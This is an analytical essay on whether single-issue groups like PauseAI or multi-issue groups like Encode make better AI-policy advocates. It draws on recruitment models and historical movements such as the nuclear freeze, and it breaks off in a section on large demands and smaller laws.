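# Single-issue and multi-issue strategy for youth and grassroots AI advocacy groups

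## The two strategies and the groups that follow them

Students and volunteers who want governments to control artificial intelligence (AI) have set up campaign groups that follow two strategies. A single-issue group campaigns on one problem or for one demand and takes no position on others. A multi-issue group campaigns on several problems under one name. PauseAI, a single-issue group that began in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a pause, which is a halt to developing more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) until agreed conditions are met. Encode, a multi-issue group that a Californian high-school student started in 2020 as Encode Justice, has worked on biased algorithms, surveillance, deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people) and catastrophic risk (the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human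 control).

People in and around these groups disagree about which strategy holds together the broader coalition, gives the clearer message and wins more in policy. A coalition here means separate organisations that act together on a shared demand or event. People disagree partly because they use "single-issue" for four things that can vary separately: the number of demands a group makes, the number of reasons its supporters have, the range of its allies, and how far-reaching a demand is.

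PauseAI makes one demand, meaning one thing it asks those in power to do. Judging by the wins listed on its current site, Encode has made several that couldn't be combined into one: outside audits of frontier AI companies, a federal law against deepfake pornography, and a rule requiring a positive act by the US president for any nuclear launch.

Supporters can back the same demand for different reasons. On 20 October 2026 an organisation called Irreplaceable held a walkout across the United States to "freeze" AI, the word many campaigners now use for a pause. Its call to join, *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, appeals to concerns about careers, backyards, privacy and lives. Someone angry about a data centre down the road could sign alongside someone who expects human extinction. The event was not strictly single-issue, though, because protesters also called on Congress for more thoughtful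 regulation, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026), a report on that day's rally outside OpenAI's headquarters.

PauseAI has only one demand, but its allies are very varied. Its logo appears on *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, along with those of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (from the US trade union federation), the Institute for Family Studies, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America.

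The requests also differ in size. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would stop the main project of some of the richest companies on earth. SB 53, a 2025 California law that Encode formally sponsored, makes those companies disclose their safety measures and protects employees who report risks. Most of the gap between these two comes from how much each asks for, rather than from the choice between one issue and many.

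### Encode

Encode began with a single-issue strategy. In November 2020 Californians voted on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail (money that a defendant puts up to stay out of jail before trial) with algorithms that score how risky each defendant would be to release. Sneha Revanur, then 15, thought the algorithms were biased, and that July she launched what Encode Justice, in its own history, calls "a single-issue campaign" against the measure. The campaign asked people only to vote no. The measure lost by 13 percentage points. Encode Justice says that it "helped" defeat it in coalition with other Californian groups, which is probably as much as a four-month-old student campaign can claim in a statewide vote.

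When the campaign against the ballot measure ended on election day, Revanur had many more students than she had started with, and they decided to keep going and look for further problems. At least by its own account, then, Encode Justice widened its focus because the group was still there after its first campaign was over. Its early work stayed close to criminal justice and surveillance, according to InfluenceWatch's profile, *Encode Justice*. InfluenceWatch is a conservative website that tracks advocacy groups, and the profile is best read with that in mind. The group later took up disinformation, the erosion of democracy, job losses and catastrophic risk. It came to describe its subject as the "full spectrum" of AI risks and called the choice between present and future harms a false one.

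Its students worked in chapters, more than 50 of them at one point, and each chapter could choose to work on almost any issue involving algorithms. The leader of the North Carolina chapter told EFF (the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organisation) that high-school and college students there had lobbied the town council of Cary to adopt a model bill on police surveillance, lobbied the state legislature on social media addiction and young people's data, run workshops, and collected testimony from students about surveillance in schools. They were planning a facial recognition campaign next.

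AI 2030, a call for action from Encode Justice, combined this range of issues in one platform. It asked policymakers around the world to pass rules by 2030 that would protect young people's rights and livelihoods as AI develops. Encode Justice called the appeal "intergenerational" because older people could join it, but based it on the interests of the young. It argued that they have a "unique stake" in AI, more than any other generation, because they will inherit the world that today's systems shape, which is an argument that a trade union or policy institute cannot quite make about its members.

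Membership grew from about 600 students in October 2023, according to InfluenceWatch, to 1,300 across more than 40 US states and 30 countries, according to Encode's undated *Our Chapters* page. By the time of the later count, the group had dropped "Justice" from its name. The change was significant because Encode Justice had called its name a guiding philosophy, meaning that people must encode justice and safety into the technologies they build. Encode's current site gives no reason for the change. The students once spoke of their generation's future on every inhabited continent, but Encode now fights "to make AI work for the American people" and calls itself both pro-human and pro-AI. The new language could be a bid for conservative allies in Washington, but that is a guess.

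Encode's 2026 agenda is still broad. The group warns that AI can enable bioweapons, hurt children, erode individual liberty and escape human control. The eight wins it lists cover issues ranging from deepfake pornography to the terms on which OpenAI became a for-profit company. But three of the eight are state laws on the safety practices of frontier AI companies, and none concerns bail, sentencing or policing, the issues the group started with. Encode is still a multi-issue group by the definition above, but it focuses much more on catastrophic risk than it did in 2020.

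The organisation has changed even more than the agenda. In 2026 Encode describes itself as "a small advocacy team" and names ten staff, seven of them in Washington. Its front page no longer mentions the student chapters. The staff include a lawyer who clerked for two federal judges and advised the deputy secretary of commerce, and a former legislative aide who was the lead staffer on SB 53. Revanur partly explained the change in a May 2026 podcast interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She said Encode began as a network of unpaid students and found it difficult to turn their energy into results, so it shifted to bringing together groups that already had a stake in AI policy, including bereaved mothers, family-first conservatives and Hollywood actors.

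This complicates any comparison with PauseAI. Encode has recently relied on a paid staff of policy professionals and on demands that legislators could grant in a single session, so its choice to work on many issues is only one of the differences that might explain any results it has had.

### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He had put his job on hold because, according to PauseAI's *About Us*, he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI. Only a handful of people came to the first public action, a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

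The demand has hardly changed since. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* calls for a global halt to frontier AI development "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control". Even if engineers solved the safety problem, the condition of democratic control would still apply. PauseAI outlines two ways to achieve a halt. One is an international treaty that a few countries would start and others would join, as happened with blinding laser weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals. The other is to use the supply chain for AI chips, which is so concentrated that one company could hold up the whole chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used in training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML.

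By mid-2026, PauseAI's leadership was putting all the emphasis on the treaty. That summer, chief executive Maxime Fournes and his co-author Matilda da Rui set out the organisation's thinking in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They write that the group asks for a binding international agreement and never for one country to stop alone. They treat the pause as a means of preventing catastrophe and would back a better one if it emerged. They keep to a single demand because they think a movement can't rally behind a hedged list of policies.

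PauseAI's supporters share one demand but have different reasons for it. In a comment under that post, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join there care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances around AI. PauseAI also deliberately appeals to other worries when it recruits. One of its 2026 campaigns, "AI is not just coming for your job", starts with fear of unemployment and then moves on to catastrophic risk.

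PauseAI grew through the chat platform Discord. Meindertsma opened a server, and some of the volunteers who met there started groups in their own countries. After two years PauseAI counted more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries, and a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk, allowed it to advertise four paid posts. The institute is also on Encode's list of funders, so it has funded both strategies. By mid-2026 PauseAI had more than 15 national groups, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had spent less than $600,000 since 2023.

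These national groups set their own strategy, and PauseAI notes that they typically have their own websites and legal entities. PauseAI France has more than a hundred paying members and staff on its own payroll. PauseAI Deutschland's *Vor dem Digital-Gipfel* (2026), a press release about a rally of some 90 people at the Brandenburg Gate on 1 November, shows how a chapter adapts the common demand to its own government. The German group, which has 15 local branches, asked its government to open negotiations on an international AI agreement with other EU members and partners such as Britain, which it could do even though it cannot pause frontier AI worldwide.

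PauseAI's chapters can't change its message. Since a reorganisation that began in December 2025, PauseAI has run as a federation under a charter. Each chapter adopts a small set of common documents (values, mission, public positions, guidance on messaging and a code of conduct) and may add to them but not contradict them. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the global organisation can revoke, and they pass important press requests to its communications director. Da Rui and Fournes present these rules as protection against mission drift, a group's gradual move away from the purpose its supporters joined for. By contrast, a student chapter of the old Encode Justice in North Carolina could choose its own issues without damaging the national message, because that message was already broad.

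Any such structure is fragile because it depends on volunteers. Da Rui and Fournes say that in the early years, local groups sometimes folded because one or two people got busy or moved away. The German chapter now tries to keep each branch going if its leader leaves. In the United States, *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders* advertises an unpaid role of five to ten hours a week, plus a summer internship that fits the academic calendar, which is sensible because many likely recruits are students.

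PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, but its demand is nearly identical. Holly Elmore founded and runs it, and it has been a California nonprofit since 24 January 2024, according to registration details given by PauseAI. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, she describes public education, lobbying and local organising for a treaty to pause frontier AI. On its donation page, *PauseAI US*, the organisation says that most of its good effect will probably come from making moderate safety measures easier to pass, with or without the treaty.

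Outsiders have had trouble telling the two apart. After an attack on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Goldman (2026) had to explain in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* that PauseAI US was "a separate organization". Later in 2026, Fournes emailed supporters to say that the global group, PauseAI, "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". A volunteer posted the email on the forum LessWrong under the title *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. The passages that commenters quote from it are about how to talk about people who work at AI companies. PauseAI condemns harmful actions but will not attack anyone's character, because it considers such attacks contrary to its commitment to nonviolence. Elmore publicly argues that working for these companies is wrong and that people should say so to their employees.

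Several commenters thought the rule against judging character was absurd, and others thought the break was overdue. The quoted passages show no disagreement about the pause itself, so agreeing on one demand had not been enough to hold the two organisations together. The shared name had also hurt the global group. One commenter had hesitated to join PauseAI UK because they thought PauseAI shared Elmore's approach.

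## The arguments for one demand and for many

### PauseAI's case

Da Rui and Fournes explain PauseAI's strategy with an imaginary meeting in which a policy expert briefs a member of the European Parliament on catastrophic risk. By the end the parliamentarian more or less believes the expert, but she does nothing, because acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government wants to attract, and none of her voters has written to her about the issue. Something similar happened at PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026, where the parliamentarian Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group but asked for more public support.

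They argue that such a politician lacks a constituency, meaning organised voters whom she can see and count. They borrow from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who thought that politicians notice a movement for its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Thousands of amateur letters can show numbers and commitment, and they don't need to persuade anyone because experts can make the argument separately. The letters show unity if they all ask for the same thing.

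Critics pointed to a one-off executive ban that had no constituency behind it, and Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without one. He still thinks a lasting international pause needs a constituency, partly because a new leader can lift a ban as quickly as the previous one imposed it. He and da Rui also acknowledge that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without much of a constituency. They respond that companies and governments have far stronger incentives to carry on with AI than with cloning, which is hard to dispute.

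None of this requires a single demand, though. Trade unions have members whom politicians can count, and they bargain over pay, pensions and safety at once. PauseAI's argument for a single demand rests mostly on the danger of mission drift or capture by outsiders. Fournes says that a movement is much harder to capture if it formed around a precise request. If a government offered a voluntary code of conduct and called it a pause, supporters who had signed up for a binding treaty could tell the difference, but people who had joined out of general anger at AI companies might not. Da Rui and Fournes cite Occupy Wall Street as a movement whose members shared a grievance but had no clear demand.

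One commenter under their post relayed a worry that industry would take over the movement's victories anyway, as happened with the Interstate Commerce Commission, a former US transport regulator. Another replied that this would count against every attempt at regulation, including one that lobbyists negotiated in private. That seems right, but even when a movement makes a precise demand, legislators can still pass something else.

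A fixed demand also makes it harder for a group to change course when it needs to. PauseAI sees a pause as only a means, but it has put the word in its name and recruited people to ask for one. The better it guards against drift, the harder such a change will be.

### Encode's case

In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Revanur said, "If you do everything, you will win." She was talking about methods rather than issues, and meant that people with little time and no way to know which efforts will work should try many of them.

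Encode Justice's reasons for working on many issues are clearer in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), a letter it wrote with the Future of Life Institute to leaders in Congress. The students wrote that they refused to "bury our heads in the sand" about catastrophic AI or to abandon their unfinished work on existing harms. The two organisations proposed three federal policies meant to deal with both, so they thought at least some laws could serve people with either worry.

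The other reason has to do with allies. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the bereaved mothers, conservatives and actors whom Encode brings together are "strange bedfellows" with very different goals. All of them opposed preemption, a proposed federal law that would stop US states from regulating AI. She finds the public's views on AI varied and often half-formed, so she is wary of claiming to speak for the public and would rather let groups with settled views speak for themselves. This is almost a direct reply to PauseAI. Da Rui and Fournes want to organise diffuse concern into one constituency, which Revanur doubts she could honestly represent.

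Her interviewer asked whether such a coalition would end up pursuing only the lowest common denominator. Revanur called this a fair concern and admitted that preemption was the easy case, since people with different goals unite more easily to oppose something than to support it. To guard against this, Encode decides in advance what it won't support, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, checks partners' child-safety bills for their effect on free speech. Encode also relies on trust built over three fights against preemption, so partners who dislike a line in a bill call to ask about it and often end up accepting it. Both safeguards depend on experienced staff who stay for years, which a network of student volunteers would struggle to provide.

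Some campaigners who worry most about extinction also want to build on more widely shared concerns, above all the concentration of wealth and power. They would take the argument to unions, churches and town halls, and spend less time correcting people's mistakes about data centres. The Pittsburgh AI Safety Coalition, founded in 2026, is an early attempt at this. Its members include a student effective altruism group, the University of Pittsburgh's Democrats and two unions with about 1,000 members each. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues more generally that a broader base may be the only way for the field to get what it wants.

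### A model with two issues

*Thoughts on single issue vs. multi issue positioning* explains why an animal advocate named Emre stopped believing that a single-issue group must attract the most people. Emre had thought that such a group gives nobody a second reason to stay away. The essay places everyone in a society on two scales, one for the issue a group wants to advance and one for some other issue. Two kinds of people then cause trouble for the single-issue group. Some agree with it, but the issue has low salience for them (it matters little when they decide whom to support), so they don't join. Others care intensely about the second issue. They argue with members on the opposite side of it, ask where the group stands, and leave disappointed when it stays silent after a shocking event.

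In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 people who favour limits on AI, a single-issue group recruits 10%, whatever they think about a second issue. A multi-issue group that endorses the second issue recruits 20% of the people who support it and none of those who oppose it.

| View of the second issue | People | Single-issue group recruits | Multi-issue group recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 500 | 50 | 100 |
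| Neutral | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Oppose | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 130 |

If only 300 people support the second issue and 400 oppose it, the multi-issue group recruits 60 supporters and 30 neutral people, or 90 in total, which is fewer than the single-issue group recruits. At these rates, endorsing the second issue increases total recruitment whenever its supporters outnumber its opponents. If the endorsement raised recruitment among supporters by only half, to 15%, supporters would have to outnumber opponents by more than two to one.

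Emre's essay gives rules of thumb for when each strategy does better. Taking a side on a second issue does a group little harm if most people already agree on it, or if people who care about the first issue tend to agree on it. Taking a side also helps when people care little about the first issue, because the group can earn respect on one they do care about. A single-issue strategy does better when the first issue is extremely polarised.

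Extreme polarisation over the second issue favours taking a side, because silence offends both camps. In the example with 400 opponents, suppose the single-issue group's recruitment falls to 5% among both supporters and opponents. It then recruits 15 supporters, 30 neutral people and 20 opponents, for a total of 65, compared with the multi-issue group's 90.

How many supporters an AI group loses by taking on a second issue depends largely on the issue. Hardly anyone campaigns in favour of deepfake pornography, so Encode probably loses few supporters by opposing it. Child safety is also popular, but Calvin's checks on free speech show that particular bills can still divide people. Revanur said in May that AI was gaining salience faster than any other issue, although she didn't expect it to decide many votes in 2026. If that continues, an AI group should have less need of other issues to attract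 people.

The model is crude, and a commenter pointed out that it allows only two positions on the second issue. In practice, the issue's keenest supporters may reject a group that takes a moderate position, while a stronger position drives moderates away. People may also assume that a group with one left-wing or right-wing opinion holds all of that side's other opinions. Either effect would shrink the multi-issue group's advantage.

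Another commenter thought the evidence favoured single-issue groups, because charity evaluators and funders such as GiveWell and Open Philanthropy overwhelmingly support them. That is weak evidence, since these funders may find narrow programmes easier to measure. The commenter's better point was that different reasons for a change can work against each other. For example, an environmental argument against beef can lead people to eat chicken instead, so more animals suffer.

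Commenting on other issues also risks getting them wrong. Emre has spent thousands of hours thinking about animal advocacy, still regrets having said some things about it in 2018, and expects to make similar mistakes on less familiar subjects. Other campaigns usually want help with the contested parts of their issue, where an outsider is most likely to make mistakes. A group can decline these requests without seeming to disagree only if it never comments on other issues.

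Adding issues can also override supporters' consent. If leaders use an organisation built for one issue to work on another, some supporters will have backed a cause they would never have chosen. Emre thinks an organisation should state at the start which issues it will cover, or let its members vote on adding more. Encode's first expansion seems to meet this standard, since the students who had fought the bail measure decided to look for further problems. In the comments, a volunteer for an animal-focused political party agreed about trust but hoped the party could take on other issues by following values its supporters already shared.

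The essay's case for multi-issue groups is strongest in societies where people distrust strangers. If people support an organisation only once their relationship with it scores above 50 points, they might start with 20 points in a high-trust society and none in a low-trust one. Each shared position adds points, so a single-issue group may have too few positions to pass 50. Emre's impression is that in Turkey most of the powerful advocacy groups work on several issues, and all the largest nongovernmental organisations at least signal where they stand on the divide between secular and religious people. If that holds elsewhere, a federation like PauseAI's, with the same public positions in every country, will find it much harder to win support in some countries than in others.

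### One demand for any reason

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has tried to get the benefits of both strategies by making one demand and welcoming any reason for it. She says her supporters include artists worried about copyright and their jobs, actors who want control over digital copies of themselves, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries. Her own greatest fear is extinction. She argues that all these people would be better off if companies stopped building more powerful systems that they don't understand, so nobody has to choose between preventing present harms and preventing future ones.

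This works well for harms that grow with the power of AI, such as job losses, but less well for harms that existing systems already cause. A pause on new frontier models would leave today's image generators running, so a girl whose classmates make fake nude pictures of her would still need a law against making them. Encode can campaign for such a law under its own name, but a group that demands only a pause cannot.

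Elmore's approach is also looser than da Rui and Fournes's. They too accept recruits who come for other reasons, but they want the public message to stay on catastrophic risk and distance themselves from general hostility to AI. They worry that people will see PauseAI as a movement against technology.

### Whether a pause is bad politics

A common objection to PauseAI is that its demand, however sensible, puts off the politicians it needs. Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, drew a lesson from opponents of housebuilding in Britain. Their most effective organisation, the Campaign to Protect Rural England, doesn't mention stopping housebuilding in its name, but it helped to create planning rules under which developers often can't build. Clare suggested that AI campaigners ask for safety audits, ethics reviews, economic analyses and compensation for displaced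 workers. A company that couldn't meet these requirements wouldn't release its model.

Commenters doubted the comparison because housebuilders are much weaker than AI companies and no country fears losing a housebuilding race. They added that opponents of genetically modified crops and nuclear power had attacked the technology openly and still won restrictions. Survey results posted in the comments suggested that regulation was moderately more popular than a pause. A pause on AI research had 51% support and 25% opposition, while regulation like that of the US Food and Drug Administration had 70% support and 21% opposition.

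Clare's alternative also shows that the dispute is about how far-reaching a demand is, which doesn't depend on how many demands a group makes. He replaced one demand with at least four, but one commenter pointed out that if no company could prove its models safe, the result would be much the same as a pause. A single-issue group, by contrast, could campaign only for legal protection for whistleblowers, a more modest demand.

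Leicht made a sharper version of the objection in *Press Play To Continue* in 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction. Leicht, who writes on AI policy and had already warned against building a popular AI safety movement, thinks a pause could pass only with votes from people who support it for many different reasons. He expects groups concerned with jobs, the environment or inequality to shape the details, because they have more power than groups concerned with catastrophic risk. Politicians would want a victory before the next primaries and would leave the treaty for later. He argues that a pause in the United States alone would send chips, money and talent to other countries and leave everyone less safe.

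This is a serious problem for Elmore's approach, but its severity depends on the size of the demand as well as the mixture of reasons for supporting it. If a mixed coalition wins only part of a disclosure law, companies still disclose something, whereas a partial global pause might do more harm than good. PauseAI asks only for an international agreement, but it would have little control over a bill that other groups had the votes to pass.

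A supporter of a pause replied that anyone with enough influence to make the idea popular would also have some influence over the details, and someone else noted that the data-centre bill already included export controls. Leicht answered the supporter that people concerned about catastrophic risk could easily be strong enough to damage their own position but too weak to steer the coalition. That may be true, but if they are that weak, they would probably not win much without allies.

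Defenders of bold demands often say that such demands help even when they fail. Sociologists call this the radical flank effect, in which a radical group makes a moderate one look reasonable by comparison. PauseAI US expects to do most of its good this way. One of Clare's commenters cited Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and, in the commenter's view, helped make a 2050 target mainstream. The 2050 target did come after the demand, but other pressures could have produced it.

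Leicht replies that the effect depends on moderates who want a milder version of the same policy, and he can't find any in Congress. Within hours of the data-centre bill's introduction, moderate Democrats attacked it as "idiocy" and "China First". Condemning a pause could become an easy way for politicians to show that they aren't against technology. But moderate bills can also fail. AI companies fiercely opposed SB 1047, a fairly light Californian safety bill, and the governor vetoed it in 2024.

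### Room for both kinds of group

Perhaps no group has to do everything. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the movement strategist Bill Moyer, who argued in 2001 that a lasting movement needs people in four roles. Citizens understand the problem and make concern about it normal. Change agents organise those citizens, reformers work on policy inside institutions, and rebels force the issue onto the agenda through defiance. Moyer thought a movement tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

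Da Rui and Fournes classify PauseAI as a change agent, and ControlAI and MIRI, two organisations that develop policy on frontier AI, as reformers. They describe rebels as groups that build on general anger at AI, and insist that PauseAI's own protests are meant to show the size of its constituency. They don't classify Encode, but its work on bills makes it mostly a reformer, though its coalition-building is closer to the work of a change agent. They call the scheme a heuristic. Because it divides groups by what they do, either a single-issue or a multi-issue group could fill any of the four roles.

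Some evidence suggests that activists can work this way. Levitsky's *Niche Activism* draws on 31 interviews from 2000 with founders and leaders of 15 gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender organisations in Chicago. The organisations specialised in lawsuits, lobbying, protest, support services or cultural work. Many activists disliked one another's methods, and activists of colour felt that the largest organisations ignored their concerns. Most still saw the field as a division of labour in which their own group was necessary but couldn't succeed alone. Lawyers from three organisations that might have competed for the same money consulted one another on cases instead.

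Rick Garcia, a lobbyist, gave Levitsky an example of the radical flank effect. His group found that the county board was promising gay residents an antidiscrimination law while telling conservatives something different. He told the protest group Queer Nation, whose members disrupted a board meeting by throwing waffles while Garcia sat there in his suit and shrugged. The board's president then called him in to ask how they could move forward. Both groups wanted the same law, and Leicht thinks this condition is missing in the case of a pause.

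Levitsky's findings may not transfer well to AI. She studied how activists saw their movement, not whether specialisation won them more laws. The organisations she studied differed mainly in their methods and the people they served, so she doesn't directly compare single-issue and multi-issue groups. The activists also already belonged to a community that outsiders had defined and mistreated, and she expected movements without such a shared identity to find cooperation harder. People who worry about AI have little else in common, and they don't always share the same worries.

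The two-issue example gives a more direct reason to want both kinds of group. The population in that example has 500 supporters of the second issue, 300 neutral people and 200 opponents. If both groups exist, the multi-issue group can recruit 100 supporters and the single-issue group can still recruit 20 opponents. Another 30 neutral people join one or the other, bringing the total to 150, more than either group could recruit alone. But this works only if the 20 opponents don't hold the multi-issue group's opinions against the single-issue group. A commenter told da Rui and Fournes that the public would keep crediting and blaming PauseAI and PauseAI US for each other's actions, whatever the disclaimers, unless one of them changed its name.

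## What earlier movements and experiments show

### Gamson's 53 protest groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson compared single-issue and multi-issue groups, using a random sample of 53 American groups that had challenged people in power between 1800 and 1945. Many were trade unions. He counted a group as successful if its opponents accepted it as a legitimate voice for the people it represented, or if those people gained what it had asked for. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005), a review of research on nonviolent protest, reports that 49% of the groups won most or all of the gains they sought. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) reports that single-issue groups were more successful than multi-issue groups.

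Gamson mostly used tables that compared groups' success with one feature at a time. Such tables can't show whether focusing on a single issue helped groups succeed, or whether single-issue groups did better because they also tended to want less or quarrel less. Critics added that the groups may have affected one another's chances, as when one union's victory makes the next one easier.

Gamson published his data, so other researchers could try better methods. Steedly and Foley (1979), in *The success of protest groups*, analysed many features together. The best predictor of failure was a goal of replacing or destroying an established group. The next most important features, all of which helped, were the number of alliances, freedom from internal factions, and specific and limited goals, in that order.

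In a much more critical re-analysis of Gamson's work in 1980, Jack Goldstone found that a group's organisation and tactics had no effect on its success, and that groups tended to win during national crises. Gamson and others disputed this, and Giugni describes a long argument over methods. If Goldstone was right, an AI group's choice of strategy matters less than whether the group still exists when a crisis comes.

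Neither PauseAI nor Encode wants to take over AI companies, so neither has the kind of goal that usually failed. Demanding a pause is closer to that kind of goal, though, and any disadvantage this brings would also apply to a multi-issue group that demanded one.

### Protests against nuclear reactors

Piazza and Wang (2020), in *Claim Specialization, Tactical Diversity and the Protest Environment*, asked why some protests against planned American nuclear reactors worked better than others. Piazza's dissertation, *Firm Behavior and the Emergence of Activism in Stigmatized Industries* (2016), contains an earlier version of the study with a detailed account of the method. The study used records of 241 planned reactors and of 341 protests against nuclear power that the New York Times reported between 1960 and 1995. The researchers paired each protest with every unfinished reactor within 100 miles,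 producing 1,169 pairs, and followed each pair until the reactor joined the grid or was abandoned. For each protest, they counted the causes people raised besides nuclear power.

The more causes protesters raised besides nuclear power, the less likely the reactor was to be cancelled. This held after the researchers allowed for the protest's size, its distance from the reactor, any violence and recent nuclear accidents nearby. They think extra causes divide the public's limited attention. Some activists also wanted to link nuclear power to socialism, workers' rights and gay rights, which let industry representatives portray the whole movement as idealists with a hidden purpose. Others, such as the Clamshell Alliance, opposed only nuclear power.

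Protesters who used a wider range of tactics did better, especially if they raised few other causes. This fits both Revanur's advice to try everything and PauseAI's preference for one demand.

The evidence has some serious weaknesses. About half of the reactors that American utilities ordered were cancelled, partly because of rising costs, the 1973 oil crisis and weak demand for electricity. Most of the protests took place in cities and very few at or near a reactor site, so the data probably pair some reactors with protests that had little to do with them. The researchers also worried that some unmeasured feature of a reactor might both attract protesters with many causes and make cancellation less likely. To check, they used the length of the newspaper article about a protest to predict how many causes it had. That works only if article length has no other connection with cancellation,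 but important protests may get longer articles and also affect cancellation.

The study also compares protests rather than groups. A multi-issue group can hold a rally about one issue, and Encode can campaign against preemption without mentioning deepfakes. So the results support keeping each event focused more than they support limiting a whole organisation to one issue.

Piazza and Wang accept that breadth helps a group recruit. They cite a 2014 study by Michael Heaney and Fabio Rojas, which found that in the American anti-war movement after 11 September 2001, organisations with several causes and constituencies were better at bringing people to demonstrations. A group may therefore face a trade-off between attracting more people and getting more out of each protest.

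Wang believes that a movement can avoid the trade-off if varied people unite behind one issue. In an interview for *Successful Protests Require Diversity and Focus* (Chupaska, 2020), he contrasted the 2017 Women's March with the protests after police killed George Floyd in 2020. Both drew very diverse crowds, but the Floyd protesters concentrated on police brutality and racism, while the Women's March also took in causes such as climate change. Wang thinks the divisions that followed help explain why the march led to so little political action.

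Only weeks after those protests began, Wang cited the Minneapolis city council's efforts to dismantle its police department as a sign of their promise. Voters in the city rejected a plan to replace the department in November 2021, which shows that a diverse movement with a focused message can still lose a vote on its boldest demand.

### After a victory

A single-issue group that gets what it wants may lose its reason to exist. Faupel (2010), in *The pitfalls of winning*, studied this problem in two American women's organisations, the National American Woman Suffrage Association and the National Woman's Party. She used their periodicals from 1910 to 1930 to track how strongly each expressed a collective spirit before and after American women won a constitutional right to vote in 1920.

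Faupel found that single-issue organisations reacted faster and more sharply to changes around them but struggled to keep people mobilised over the long term. Two organisations are too few to support a general rule, and the tone of a periodical is only a rough guide to what members were doing.

The British group Just Stop Oil is a more recent example. It demanded an end to new oil and gas licences, and a government that had promised this took office in 2024. The group then demanded a treaty to end fossil fuel use by 2030, but it gave up street protests in 2025. Encode Justice, by contrast, kept going after its victory over the bail measure by taking on more problems.

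Activism doesn't always decline after a victory. In another chapter of the dissertation, Piazza and Fabrizio Perretti found that anti-nuclear activity increased in nearby communities after a reactor was cancelled. The difference may be that activists still had plenty of other reactors to oppose, while the vote was a final goal. A pause would probably be more like the reactor cancellation, because countries would have to keep enforcing it and companies would keep trying to end it. PauseAI is more likely to have trouble keeping volunteers through years without a victory.

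### The nuclear freeze

The campaign that most resembles PauseAI's began in 1980, when Randall Forsberg, a defence analyst and doctoral student at MIT, published a four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and aircraft that carried them. In *Freeze AI!*, Lovely (2026) presents the campaign as a model for people who want to stop the race to build more powerful AI.

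Forsberg thought the public avoided campaigns against single weapons because they involved technical arguments and asked one country to act alone. Her alternative, a freeze on the whole arms race, was also a single demand. It asked for far more but was simpler to explain, and she expected it to be more popular. PauseAI makes a similar bet when it asks for an international halt instead of a list of safety rules.

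The first test came that same year in western Massachusetts, where Randy Kehler, a Vietnam draft resister, and other local activists put a freeze proposal on the ballot in three state senate districts. It won 59% of the vote in districts that Ronald Reagan carried in the presidential election. Similar proposals later passed almost everywhere they appeared, in votes that covered about a third of the American electorate. On 12 June 1982, an estimated one million people marched to Central Park in New York, then the largest protest in American history.

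The supporters had little else in common. Lovely lists mainstream Democrats, radical pacifists, retired admirals, Hollywood celebrities, trade unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. The historian Henry Maar thinks religious groups mattered most, above all the Catholic bishops. The campaign had grown out of the anti-war left, but its organisers looked for support from both parties and ran education campaigns to reach people outside their base.

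Reagan also unintentionally helped the nuclear freeze movement. Members of his administration spoke as if the country could survive a nuclear war, and one defence official said everyone would make it if there were "enough shovels to go around". A simple demand probably spreads faster when people are already frightened, so Forsberg's wording can't fully explain the movement's size.

The freeze never happened. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution supporting one in 1983, but the Senate did not, and both countries went on building weapons. By the 1984 election, the public had turned its attention from nuclear weapons to the economy, according to the textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements*. The campaign's organisation survived by taking on a broader purpose, much as Encode Justice did. It eventually became Peace Action, which opposes war as well as nuclear weapons.

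The movement seemed to change what Reagan said and did. Fuller cites research that credits it with making him soften his language about winning a nuclear war and with strengthening supporters of arms control in Congress. These changes eventually led to the first U.S.-Soviet agreement to reduce nuclear arms. That agreement came in 1987, however, two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power, and his willingness to negotiate may have mattered more than the marches.

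PauseAI could take some encouragement from this, since even a failed demand for a freeze may have led governments to negotiate. But half-measures were useful in arms control because fewer missiles made both countries somewhat safer, whereas Leicht expects an AI pause in one country alone to reduce safety.

### Large demands and smaller laws

Like the freeze, the Townsend movement made a large demand that ended in a smaller result. In 1934 it began to demand $200 a month for every American aged 60 or over, paid for by a sales tax. Congress never adopted the plan, but *The Outcomes of Social Movements* credits the movement with influencing the Social Security Act of 1935, which gave older people more modest help.

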